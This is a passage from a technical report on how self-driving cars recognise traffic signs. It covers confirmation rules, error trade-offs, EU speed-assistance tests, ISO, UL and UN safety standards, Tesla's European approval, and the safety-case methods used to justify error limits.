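| 7 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1,850 | 0.7 s | 9.7 m |
| 8 | 1 in 62 million | 1 in 230 | 0.8 s | 11.1 m |

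A car that acts on one detection almost never misses a sign, but it falsely detects one in nearly half of all 12-frame stretches that contain no sign. Requiring six detections almost eliminates these false signs, but the car misses more real ones and travels at least 8 m farther before acting.

The car has far more chances to accept a phantom stop sign than to miss a real one. In an hour it drives through 3,000 separate 12-frame stretches but passes perhaps ten stop signs. If it required six detections, it would accept a phantom about every 30 hours and miss a real sign about every 2,000 hours. If it required seven, it would accept a phantom about every 670 hours and miss a real sign about every 185 hours. Going from six to seven prevents about 6.5 phantoms for every extra sign missed, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a stop sign does less than 6.5 times as much harm as accepting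 a phantom.

The best rule also changes with speed. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 17 m in 12 frames. At 75 km/h, it would cover the same distance in only eight frames, and in practice it would have less than 17 m available because it needs more distance to brake. With eight frames, a rule requiring six detections misses one real sign in 26. To bring misses back below one in 20,000, the developer would have to accept signs after three detections, but the car would then accept a phantom sign in one of every 170 eight-frame stretches.

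A usable requirement therefore has to state the speed, the distance and both error rates. For example, it could require a car travelling at up to 50 km/h to confirm all but one in 20,000 stop signs at least 32 m before the line, with no more than one false detection in 30 hours of driving.

Waiting improves accuracy only if later frames add new information. If the detector mistakes a billboard for a stop sign in every frame, a rule that requires six detections takes half a second longer than a rule that requires one, and still accepts the billboard as a stop sign.

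Mishra and colleagues measured the gain on night-time video of dense Indian traffic. Their rule confirms a label when three of the last five readings match, then locks it until strong contrary evidence appears. This raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Locking the first confident reading instead lowered accuracy to 62.64%, because early mistakes became hard to correct.

The team also added its tracking, confirmation and filtering rules to another detector, YOLO-TS. Average precision across sign classes rose from 59% to 67%, but average recall fell from 67% to 58%. The tracker withheld 7.4% of that detector's boxes, mostly because it had not yet confirmed them, and a filter for small advertisements relabeled 13.4% as "unknown".

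In a live drive, the system read signs about five times per second, so at 71 km/h the car moved about 4 m between readings. Signs that stayed in view for two or three seconds gave it enough readings. Signs that appeared later, such as those at motorway exits, could pass before enough readings agreed, and this happened in a small number of high-speed frames.

### Larger models and sharper images

Engineers can also try to make recognition in each frame more reliable, but larger networks take longer per frame, so the car processes fewer frames in the same time. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) models this trade for robots working beside people. If a detector finds an object in a share *r* of frames, and detections are independent between frames, the first detection takes 1/*r* frames on average. The chance of missing the object in every frame before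 a collision is (1 − *r*)*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of frames the detector has time to process, which is smaller for a slower detector.

The model was applied to three versions of a detector called YOLOv7. The fastest had a recall of 89.0% and took 30 ms per frame, while the slowest had the highest recall, 90.4%, and took 49 ms. With a hand 25 to 50 cm from the robot and on course to hit it, the modelled chance of a collision was 46% for the fastest version and 55% for the slowest, the highest of the three. The slowest version's better recall did not make up for its longer delay.

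The same formula applies to signs. If a car has 0.2 seconds left to find a sign, the fast version gets six frames and the slow one four. If errors in each frame are independent, the fast version would miss the sign about once in 560,000 approaches and the slow one about once in 12,000. But if each version misses the same signs in every frame, extra frames don't help, and the fast version does worse, missing 11.0% of signs to the slow one's 9.6%. A developer can't choose between them without measuring how strongly errors in successive frames are correlated. The model also leaves out phantoms, which would be a disadvantage for a car that acts on its first detection.

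Image resolution involves a similar choice. In the simulated drives of Weng and Yun's *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, shrinking each side of the image by a quarter made the car run more red lights but hardly affected how well it kept to its lane. When the car used full resolution only near traffic lights, it committed 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 for a model that always used the smaller image. The software needed to know where the lights were. A map could provide the locations of permanent signs, but often not those of temporary ones.

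*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that tests where an unseen object would change the planner's decision and examines only those places in high resolution. It does not need to know where objects are. It used 22–27% of the pixels and chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5–98.7% of frames. For braking, those places form a short corridor ahead of the car. Signs usually stand beside the road, so a sign reader would have to examine other places.

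More detail can also lead to worse decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) raised the resolution of detectors for vehicles and other road objects, in most tests from 320 to 640 pixels. Among the cases where this changed how well the car's action suited the scene, the action became less suitable in 34–62%, depending on the dataset and planner. At the higher resolution, the detectors found objects they had missed but also made new false detections.

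Needless braking caused 73–96% of the harm in the main braking tests, but on a larger set of 850 scenes, 60% of the harm came from braking too little. Requiring detections to persist for three frames changed the share of harmful cases by at most 6.8 percentage points, so a short confirmation rule did not solve the problem. The study scores single decisions and does not count the distance lost to slower processing, which would be a further drawback.

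### Acting once the risk is low enough

A car that waits for a fixed number of detections waits equally long whether a mistake would be trivial or fatal. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed the symbolic perception risk method, which bases the wait on the cost of being wrong. They divided the approach to a sign into six equal intervals, with images that became sharper and less noisy as the car got closer. After each interval, the software calculates the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes for every possible reading, a measure called conditional value at risk. It combines this with the results from earlier intervals, giving recent ones more weight. The car acts once the lowest combined risk is at or below a threshold, which was €10,000 in the examples they show.

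In a simplified case with one interval, a correct reading costs nothing and a wrong one costs *C*. If the chance of a wrong reading, *p*, is below 10%, the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes is *C* × *p* / 0.1. Suppose the threshold for this average is €10,000. If a mistake would cost €50,000, the car can act once the chance of error falls to 2%. If it would cost €200,000, the car has to wait until the chance falls to 0.5%.

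Over 100 trials with German signs, raising the risk threshold let the car decide in earlier intervals, because it accepted more risk. Signs that call for the same action had similar risks, so the car could decide before telling them apart. For one sign with serious consequences if misread, the risk fell below the threshold only after the sixth interval. By the study's timing, the car had then reached the sign, too late to respond.

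The method penalizes wrong readings but not waiting, so it cannot guarantee a decision before the braking deadline. A developer could add a rule that the car takes the most cautious plausible action if the risk is still too high at the deadline. For a possible stop sign, this would mean starting to brake.

Later work has not produced an agreed threshold. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared several risk measures, including conditional value at risk, for a car near a pedestrian. The preferred path depended on both the measure and the threshold, and the paper concludes that no path is best in all cases.

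NIST's stop-sign test requires detectors to reach a confidence of 0.75 by the car's stopping distance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports a simulation in which a car approached a sign partly hidden by a tree, in heavy rain and fog. At the stopping distance of 25.55 m, the detectors' average confidence was about 0.70. A threshold slightly below 0.70 would have allowed the car to start braking in time, but the researchers had chosen 0.75 partly to limit false alarms. The confidence then fluctuated until the car was about 8 m from the sign, so the lower threshold would have worked only if the car had kept braking when the confidence dropped.

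### Slowing down before the reading is certain

A car can also respond to an unconfirmed sign without stopping for it. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (Kamale, Haesaert and Vasile, 2022) describes a planner that uses partial information. From far away, the camera may show only that a sign is present. As the car approaches, the software identifies the sign's colour, then its shape, and finally the sign itself. For a stop sign, the planner switches from normal driving to attention, then slows the car, prepares to stop and stops.

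The team compared this planner with one that waited to identify the exact sign, in 100 simulated trials with a traffic light on a slippery road and a partly hidden yield sign. The cautious planner consistently had more distance to respond. But the simulation assumed that a detected sign never disappears and that later views only add detail, so it measured the benefit of slowing early but not the harm of slowing for signs that weren't there.

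A car can stop in a shorter distance if it starts slowing while it confirms a sign. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs one second to confirm a stop sign. If it keeps its speed for that second and then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops 46 m after first detecting the sign. If it slows at 1 m/s² during that second and then brakes at the same 3 m/s², it stops after 41 m. Confirming the sign about 0.36 seconds sooner would save the same 5 m.

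If the sign turns out to be a phantom, the car has lost only 3.6 km/h. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by 1.5 m, compared with 21 m if the first car had braked to a halt. Slowing gently therefore greatly reduces the risk of a rear-end collision from *phantom braking*, which is braking for something that isn't there or doesn't concern the car.

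Even gentle slowing becomes a problem if it happens too often. With the detector in the 12-frame example, a car that slowed after three detections would do so needlessly about once a minute, and drivers behind would find it hard to predict. A developer could allow early slowing only near junctions, where stop signs are common and other drivers expect cars to slow down, and have the car wait for full confirmation elsewhere.

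Emergency braking involves the same trade-off. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup system that uses repeated sensor scans to limit false alarms. In simulations of objects crossing the car's path, it braked in 1.1% of trials where no braking was needed, but in only 76% of cases where a collision was avoidable. That may be acceptable for a backup, since the main driving system should handle most of these cases first, but missing a quarter of stop signs would be unacceptable for a sign reader with no backup.

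Waiting for more frames to confirm a sign would not prevent every case of phantom braking. According to their drivers, one car braked for a 30 sign on a parallel road and another for a 5-tonne weight limit. If the drivers are right, both cars detected real signs, which would probably have passed a six-frame rule as easily as a one-frame rule. A developer could make the car slow only gently for an implausibly low limit until the map or another sign supports it. The car would then brake less sharply for such errors but would also respond late to some genuine temporary limits.

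## What standards and laws demand of sign recognition

Two developers can set different limits from the same safety target because they assume different braking rates, traffic and shares of the risk budget. Some rules prevent this by setting a number that every product must meet, as the EU has done for systems that tell a driver the speed limit. Others, including the main rules for driverless cars, let the developer choose the number but prescribe a process for choosing and defending it.

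### The EU's numbers for speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) displays the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the vehicle back. EU law requires it in cars, vans, buses and lorries. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets out what the system must do and how to test it. The regulation has applied since 6 July 2022, and its consolidated text dates from September 2023.

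An annex lists the speed limit signs of each member state. The system has to recognise signs that show a number, including temporary and electronic ones, and signs that only imply a limit, such as end-of-motorway signs. It doesn't have to recognise limits painted on the road, or stop, yield or no-entry signs. A numbered sign should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle, so a map limit of 50 should never replace a 30 sign that the camera has read.

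The regulation tests sign reading in three ways:

| Test | What the car does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered signs | Drives past at least three different signs, conventional and electronic, whose positions are not in its map | Shows the right limit for every sign within 2.0 seconds of passing it |
| Signs that imply a limit | Drives past at least three different signs | The same |
| Road drive | Covers 400 km, with at least a quarter on each of urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways or similar, and at least 15% in darkness | Has the right limit for 90% of the distance overall and 80% on each type of road |

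Below 20 km/h, the deadline is 10 m past the sign instead of two seconds after it. In all three tests, the signs must be undamaged, uncovered and correctly placed, and the car must have a clear view of each for at least one second. The tests exclude blinding sun, fog, heavy rain and snow. Under the two-second deadline, if a sign comes into view one second before the car reaches it, the software has three seconds in total to read it.

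Three signs are too small a sample to measure the error rate, since a system that read only 37% of signs correctly would still get all three right about one time in 20. The manufacturer must also document that the system handles the rest of the catalogue, so the test checks that evidence.

The road drive measures errors by distance, which suits errors that last for kilometres, but it counts all wrong limits equally. A car that drives 100 of its 400 km in towns can show the wrong limit for 20 of those 100 km and still pass. A system that showed 50 in every 30 km/h zone would pass if those zones made up no more than a fifth of the urban distance and it made few other errors. Johanna.be's results therefore don't establish that a Tesla would fail this test. The manufacturer, the test laboratory and the approval authority agree on the route in advance, and the regulation forbids a route so extreme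 that it decides the result.

The system is also allowed to ignore conditions on a speed limit, such as the time of day or the weather, and assume the most common case. A school-zone limit that applies for two hours a day could therefore fall outside the requirement.

### Why a driver's limits may not suit a driverless car

The EU designed these numbers for cars whose drivers can overrule the system. If ISA holds the car back, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the manufacturer may not require the pedal to be pressed all the way down. The driver can also switch ISA off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Audible warnings may last no more than five seconds, to avoid annoying people. The regulation describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves responsibility for obeying the limit with the driver.

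The two-second deadline would be too late for a driverless car. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 28 m past a 30 km/h sign in that time. If it then braked at 3 m/s², it would slow to 30 km/h about 48 m into the zone. To enter the zone at 30 km/h, it would have to start braking 21 m before the sign. An attentive driver can do that without the display, because the sign is visible from the road. If the same deadline applied to a stop sign, the car could be 28 m past the line before the software had to recognise the sign.

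The accuracy requirement has the same weakness. At a steady speed, a car that uses the wrong limit for 10% of the distance does so for six minutes of every hour. A driver can notice and correct many of these errors. A driverless car would need another source to catch them, such as a second map or the behaviour of other traffic, and that source may be wrong on the same roads.

These requirements may not apply once the automation takes over, because a manufacturer may let ISA switch itself off while an automated system controls the speed and detects objects and events. The regulation's example is automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway. The exception probably doesn't cover a supervised system like Tesla's, because the driver still has to watch the road. In a driverless car, sign reading would come under the rules for automated driving, which set no comparable percentage.

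### Four standards and one missed stop sign

Suppose a driverless car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with the sun low behind the sign. The detector never reports the sign, and the car drives into the junction. Engineers would ask different questions about this failure under each of four industry standards. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

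Under ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, engineers ask whether a malfunction caused the miss, such as a loose camera cable or a software bug that discarded the detection. They set a safety goal, such as "the car must not enter a stop-controlled junction without stopping", and give it an integrity level, which was C in the earlier illustration. They then design the car to detect such faults and respond safely. The standard suggests that, at level C, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in ten million hours.

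The hardware failure limit doesn't cover a sign missed because of glare while all the equipment works as designed. The earlier stop-sign example allowed one miss every 10,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the rate allowed for hardware failures. A car could therefore have excellent hardware and still run stop signs, mainly because of its recognition model.

ISO 21448, the companion standard, covers this gap and names machine learning as a particular concern (ISO, 2022). Its first edition replaced a 2019 specification and covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5.

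In its terms, the low sun is a *triggering condition*, and the detector's difficulty with backlit signs is a *performance insufficiency*. Together they cause the detector to miss the sign, which contributes to the hazardous behaviour of driving into the junction. If the developer had never specified that the car must obey a temporary stop sign at roadworks, that would be an *insufficiency of specification*, and improving the detector's accuracy would not fix it.

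The developer has to identify such conditions, decide how much risk is acceptable, test known scenarios, and check for unknown ones. If the risk is too high, the developer can, for example, use a better sensor or restrict where and when the car drives. After release, the developer has to watch for further problems. The acceptable risk can be a number, but ISO's own example, "one accident per X km", gives no value for X.

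ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to the machine-learned component. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard exists. Engineers using it would turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data. For the missed sign, they would ask whether the training set had enough backlit stop signs, whether people had labelled them correctly, and whether the test images were independent of the training images. They would then need evidence that retraining had fixed the problem without making the detector worse at other signs.

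UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer might argue that the car reliably stops at stop signs because the camera misses few of them and the map contains most of the rest. An independent assessor would look for gaps, such as camera tests that didn't include low sun or a map that leaves out temporary signs.

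UL 4600 also calls for measurements that show whether the safety case still holds after release. If the safety case is based on one missed sign in 100,000 and the fleet's records show one in 10,000, it no longer holds, even if nobody has crashed. But UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate. A developer could follow all four standards and still choose a rate that another developer, or the public, would consider too high.

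### A risk-management profile for sign recognition

The closest thing to a governance document specifically for sign reading is Carlton and Eshete's *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, dated December 2023. NIST hosts it on its website, but it is not a NIST standard. It is version 0.0, and they call it a thesis in the text.

The profile applies NIST's general AI risk management framework to sign recognition at Level 3 and above, and assigns responsibilities to particular jobs. After the missed stop sign, whoever discovered the problem would report it to a risk specialist, who would record its likelihood, its impact and who is responsible for dealing with it. Because such a failure could kill someone, the profile calls for people to communicate the risk immediately, and to tell the public about any risk to users that the company has not yet properly mitigated.

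It also recommends that carmakers publish information about how they design and evaluate their sign readers. In the survey behind the profile, 56.6% of respondents said they would feel more comfortable if they could see test data, and 64.2% wanted to understand all the AI risks. These answers support disclosure, but they don't show what error rate people would accept.

The profile's short list of legal requirements and voluntary standards contains one US federal rule, on protecting the occupants of automated vehicles, and ISO standards for sensor interfaces and map data. None of them sets a limit on how often a car may misread a sign.

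### UN rules for automated driving

Many countries base their vehicle regulations on rules from a UN forum in Geneva. One of its earlier rules, UN Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. It also requires a system that drives at up to 60 km/h to detect other road users at least 46 m ahead. This minimum distance doesn't apply to signs, and it would be too short for stop signs, because a car braking at 3 m/s² from 60 km/h needs all 46 m to stop, which leaves no time to recognise the sign.

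On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. The rules come in two parallel texts. The first, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules.

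The technical regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. The manufacturer must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on its safety after release. It must also write a safety case showing that the driving system can safely perform the entire *dynamic driving task*. ISO's definition of this task, taken from SAE's standard, includes monitoring the driving environment and responding to objects and events.

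The manufacturer therefore has to prove that the car's perception is good enough for safe driving, and a car that regularly ran stop signs could hardly meet that requirement. But these requirements don't set a maximum miss rate or recognition delay. For the missed stop sign, an authority would examine whether the manufacturer had considered low sun, how it had tested for that condition, and whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

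Countries can add more specific requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, expects the UN rules to develop. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

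### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains. NHTSA's main tools are therefore investigations and recalls, which it has used in response to how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses and roadworks.

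In the United States, NHTSA can seek a recall for any defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if nobody thought to test for it and no rule sets a numerical limit. But developers can't know in advance how many missed signs would amount to a defect, and the evidence comes from public roads, after people have already been exposed to the danger. European approval can prevent some of that exposure if the authority tests for the right failures.

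### Tesla's approval in Europe

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers such driver assistance, so Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, an applicant has to show that its system is at least as safe as one that meets the existing requirements. The comparison covers the whole system and sets no separate limit for misread signs.

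RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence for the approval. Over more than 18 months, RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system, which it compared with data from recent Teslas without FSD. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics. RDW now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

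RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars then drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If there were none, the true incident rate is probably below one per eight million km, but this depends on what counts as relevant. A car that displays a limit of 50 in a 30 zone and drives through without hitting anyone might not be counted. RDW's explanation gives no results for sign reading, and RDW says that commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish.

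Approval throughout the EU requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Traficom had expected a vote in October 2026, but it didn't take place. The committee scheduled only 25 minutes of discussion for its meeting on 6 October (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). The next meeting moved from 1 to 15 December (The Star, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*), so EU approval is still undecided as of 5 December.

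Tesla has since gained important support. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed approval in October. On 4 December, France announced that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France had earlier opposed the system over concerns about speeding and driver monitoring. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that 12 countries have recognised the Dutch approval, and that a rejection would end the national approvals after six months.

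To win over its critics, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened driver monitoring and cut the maximum margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The driver now has to choose the margin again after every start, and must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

The smaller margin makes correct sign reading more important. In a 30 zone that the software has recognised, the highest permitted speed falls from 45 to 33 km/h. But the software adds the margin to whatever limit it is using, so if it wrongly applies a limit of 50, a 10% margin still allows 55 km/h. The change deals with intentional speeding but does little about the kind of error that Johanna.be reported.

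RDW argues that the system improves road safety when used correctly, because it supports a driver whom the car monitors continuously and strictly. It also says that the European and American versions are not comparable, which weakens any argument based on US investigations alone. The Flemish transport ministry believes that Tesla's data show "significant potential for accident prevention", according to Claims Journal. In its first explanation, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in the later one it called the system "at least as safe".

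The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) opposes the approval. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports RDW's safety claim, and that independent research has found no benefit from such assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. ETSC also objects that drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit. Tesla's smaller margin reduces this problem but does not remove it.

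ETSC also objects to the procedure. The committee meets in private, and a vote for Tesla would affect more than one company. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, by ETSC, points out that the Commission would then have to propose changes to UN Regulation 171 itself. ETSC also cites a June 2026 Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW's account of its own checks is a partial answer, but outsiders can't assess those checks without the results.

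### Fixed limits or the developer's own argument

A fixed numerical limit lets outsiders check a product without access to confidential data. Johanna.be, for example, needed only a car, its screen and the legal speed limit of each street. A fixed limit also prevents a developer from choosing a lenient target after seeing its test results and gives competing companies and their suppliers the same minimum to meet.

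A single limit on how many signs a camera may miss is hard to set because the right limit depends on the rest of the car. In the earlier stop-sign example, adding an independent map let the camera miss 50 times as many signs, so one limit would be too strict for the car with the map or too lenient for the car without it. An end-to-end model may produce no separate sign reading to measure. Developers may also focus on the official test and do less about faded signs and low sun if the test leaves them out.

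In a safety case, the developer justifies each limit for a particular car and the roads where it drives, and so can take account of all this. But the developer also chooses the assumptions, collects most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in the result. An assessor can challenge the argument, though assessors may disagree about what risk is reasonable. The public may not see the argument or the data.

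Regulators can avoid some of these problems by setting limits on the car's behavior. They could specify the share of stop signs at which it must stop before the line, and how far it may drive while applying a speed limit that is too high. Both requirements would hold at stated speeds and in conditions that include low sun and rain. The same test would work for modular and end-to-end designs, with or without a map. Regulators could also weight errors by harm, so that applying a limit of 50 in a 30 zone counts for more than applying 30 in a 50 zone.

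Such limits should probably be a minimum requirement in addition to the safety case, much as the ISA rules combine road tests with manufacturer documentation. An official test with a few hundred stop signs can expose a poor system, but it cannot confirm a miss rate as low as one in 100,000. For errors that rare, the regulator still has to examine the developer's evidence.

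## How a stated limit is justified and tested

A developer who sets a limit, such as one missed stop sign in 100,000, has to show that the limit is right and that the car meets it. Developers usually do this with a safety case like the one UL 4600 requires. The safety case splits one safety claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions behind the argument and the conditions in which it holds.

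*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument for a machine-learned component in six stages, each of which supplies part of the argument. Developers define the component's role, write its requirements, prepare the data, train the model, test it on data kept apart from development, and install it in the vehicle.

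A safety case for the claim "stop signs are recognised in time" needs at least five premises:

| Premise | Evidence a developer might offer |
|---|---|
| The engineers have identified the hazard | Records of a hazard analysis |
| The limit is strict enough | A calculation from the safety target to one missed sign in 100,000 |
| The test data represent the road | A comparison of the test images with the operational design domain |
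| The test result meets the limit | Results on signs that the developers did not use in training |
| The performance lasts in use | Monitoring records, and new tests after each update |

The claim needs all five, so a serious gap in any one of them undermines it.

### Identifying the hazard

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022), also from York, adapts HAZOP, a hazard analysis method from the chemical industry. In HAZOP, engineers take each flow through a plant and consider prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse". The York version applies similar prompts to what a vehicle perceives, and adds "intermittent".

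The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates two of the prompts. The software identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late. It had also repeatedly changed its classification of her, each time discarding the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

For a stop sign, the word "not" suggests that the car misses the sign, and "other than" suggests that it reads the sign as a yield sign. "Early" suggests an error that is easier to overlook, in which the car reads the stop sign at the next junction and brakes at the current one. For each error, the engineers record the situation, consequences and possible causes, and write a safety requirement where one is needed.

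Prompts help people think of hazards but cannot prove that the list is complete. Molloy and McDermid demonstrate the method on lane keeping and cruise control, and leave failures that affect several functions at once for later study. Engineers may also underrate a hazard they have found. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that perception errors can have critical effects even in components rated under ISO 26262 as needing only ordinary quality management. A sign reader that only displays speed limits might get that rating, and keep it after an update lets the reader set the cruise speed.

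The best available approach is to repeat the hazard analysis whenever the component's role changes or an unexpected failure occurs. Paterson and colleagues give an example from medicine. After doctors began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, a new hazard emerged in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The developers then re-examined their original analysis.

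### Justifying the limit

Paterson and colleagues' worked example is a stop-sign detector with three illustrative requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 m, locate it to within 1.2 m, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames. They translate these into a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which it must reach across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

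If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could pass even if it misses one sign in 20 in every frame. Pai's per-frame limit has the same weakness. Average precision doesn't measure when or how far away the detector finds a sign, so a model could reach 0.90 and still find signs too late. The York team recognises that developers must show that a model with the required score also meets the original three requirements.

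*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys research on writing such requirements and finds that this translation is a general weakness. Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS, but the survey concludes that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on writing clear requirements, judging whether they are sufficient and tracing them back to the safety of the vehicle. It also finds no agreed definition of robustness and few practical ways to connect a retrained model's behaviour to its original requirements. High recall does not by itself mean that a system is safe.

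Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to turn a safety limit for lane keeping into an error limit for the lane detector in a York study, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. They start from a limit of one failure to stay in the safe area per 100 million hours and derive a limit on how often the detector may be wrong for 143 frames in a row. Because errors in successive frames are related, they assume that the error rate grows by 5% with each frame. Under this assumption, the detector may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames.

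If errors in different frames were independent, the same calculation would allow errors in 86% of frames, so the limit depends almost entirely on the assumed growth in the error rate. That assumption is only a rough safety margin, because an error rate that started at 2.7% would pass 100% about halfway through the 143 frames. The team then sets the required accuracy at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as the calculation did. They justify this with other safeguards in the vehicle and validation results, but leave the full derivation to a later paper.

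A developer can respond to the criticism that a limit is arbitrary by publishing every assumption behind it and showing how the limit changes with each one. More systematic methods can also help. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a model of collision severity to set requirements for perception. It then divides them among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that assigns each contributor its average effect on the total. Even with such methods, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

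### Human sight as the yardstick

A developer can set a limit by requiring the software to recognise whatever people can, instead of deriving the limit from accident rates. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't impair people's recognition, it shouldn't impair the model's.

The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people judged whether the images showed a car, seeing each one for a fifth of a second. For each type of change, the researchers found how strong it could be before people's accuracy fell significantly. They measured strength on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the change degraded the visible image. For frost, the threshold was 0.84.

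A model's accuracy must not fall when changes to the image are below these thresholds. The model must also, below a separate set of thresholds, give the same answer for the original and altered images about as consistently as it does when the change is minimal. Developers can test this second requirement without knowing the correct answers, so it is useful for large amounts of unlabelled video.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The largest drop among models for small, low-resolution images was from 99.4% to 91.3%, when the contrast changed.

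The pass mark was partly responsible. A model passed only if its estimated loss of accuracy, plus a margin for sampling error, was zero or less. For ResNet50 with noise, the margin was about one percentage point, so the model had to score about a point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. That was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on clean images. A more practical test would permit a small, stated loss.

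Matching human sight can be too weak a standard. The accuracy requirement only compares a model's accuracy before and after the change, so a model in one of the paper's examples passes with one image in three correct both times. A developer therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy. The standard also includes no requirement for when fog hides a sign from people, but a driverless car still has to stop. A careful human driver would slow down in fog, and a test of eyesight doesn't cover that.

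In other situations the standard is stricter than necessary. A car that needs to start braking 32 m from a stop sign doesn't have to match a person who can read the sign at 150 m. If a reliable map already contains the sign, the camera can miss it without making the car unsafe. The published thresholds also apply only to recognising cars in particular sets of photographs, so a developer would need a new experiment for traffic signs.

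### Test data that represent the road

AMLAS requires data to be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete across the expected conditions. In the worked example, the developers have German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so they remove images of signs that British roads don't use. They also have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

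Leaving a condition out of a test can hide a large weakness. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser that missed 3.33% of stop signs on the German benchmark, but 32.6% when they added artificial snow to the images. If a car met a tenth of its stop signs in such snow, it would miss 6.3% overall, nearly twice the benchmark figure.

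A developer can search for such gaps and collect more data, improve the model or exclude snow from the operational design domain. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In the AMLAS example, six conditions with three or four levels each produce 1,728 combinations, although some can't occur. Artificial images can fill some gaps, but Sahu and Carlan say more research is needed on whether they can replace real images.

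A developer also can't use a set of difficult images to measure how often the car will miss signs in ordinary driving. The final test in AMLAS, by design, includes more hard cases than the car would normally meet. The developer therefore needs two datasets, one with many difficult conditions to expose faults and another that reflects normal driving to estimate the miss rate.

### How many signs without a miss

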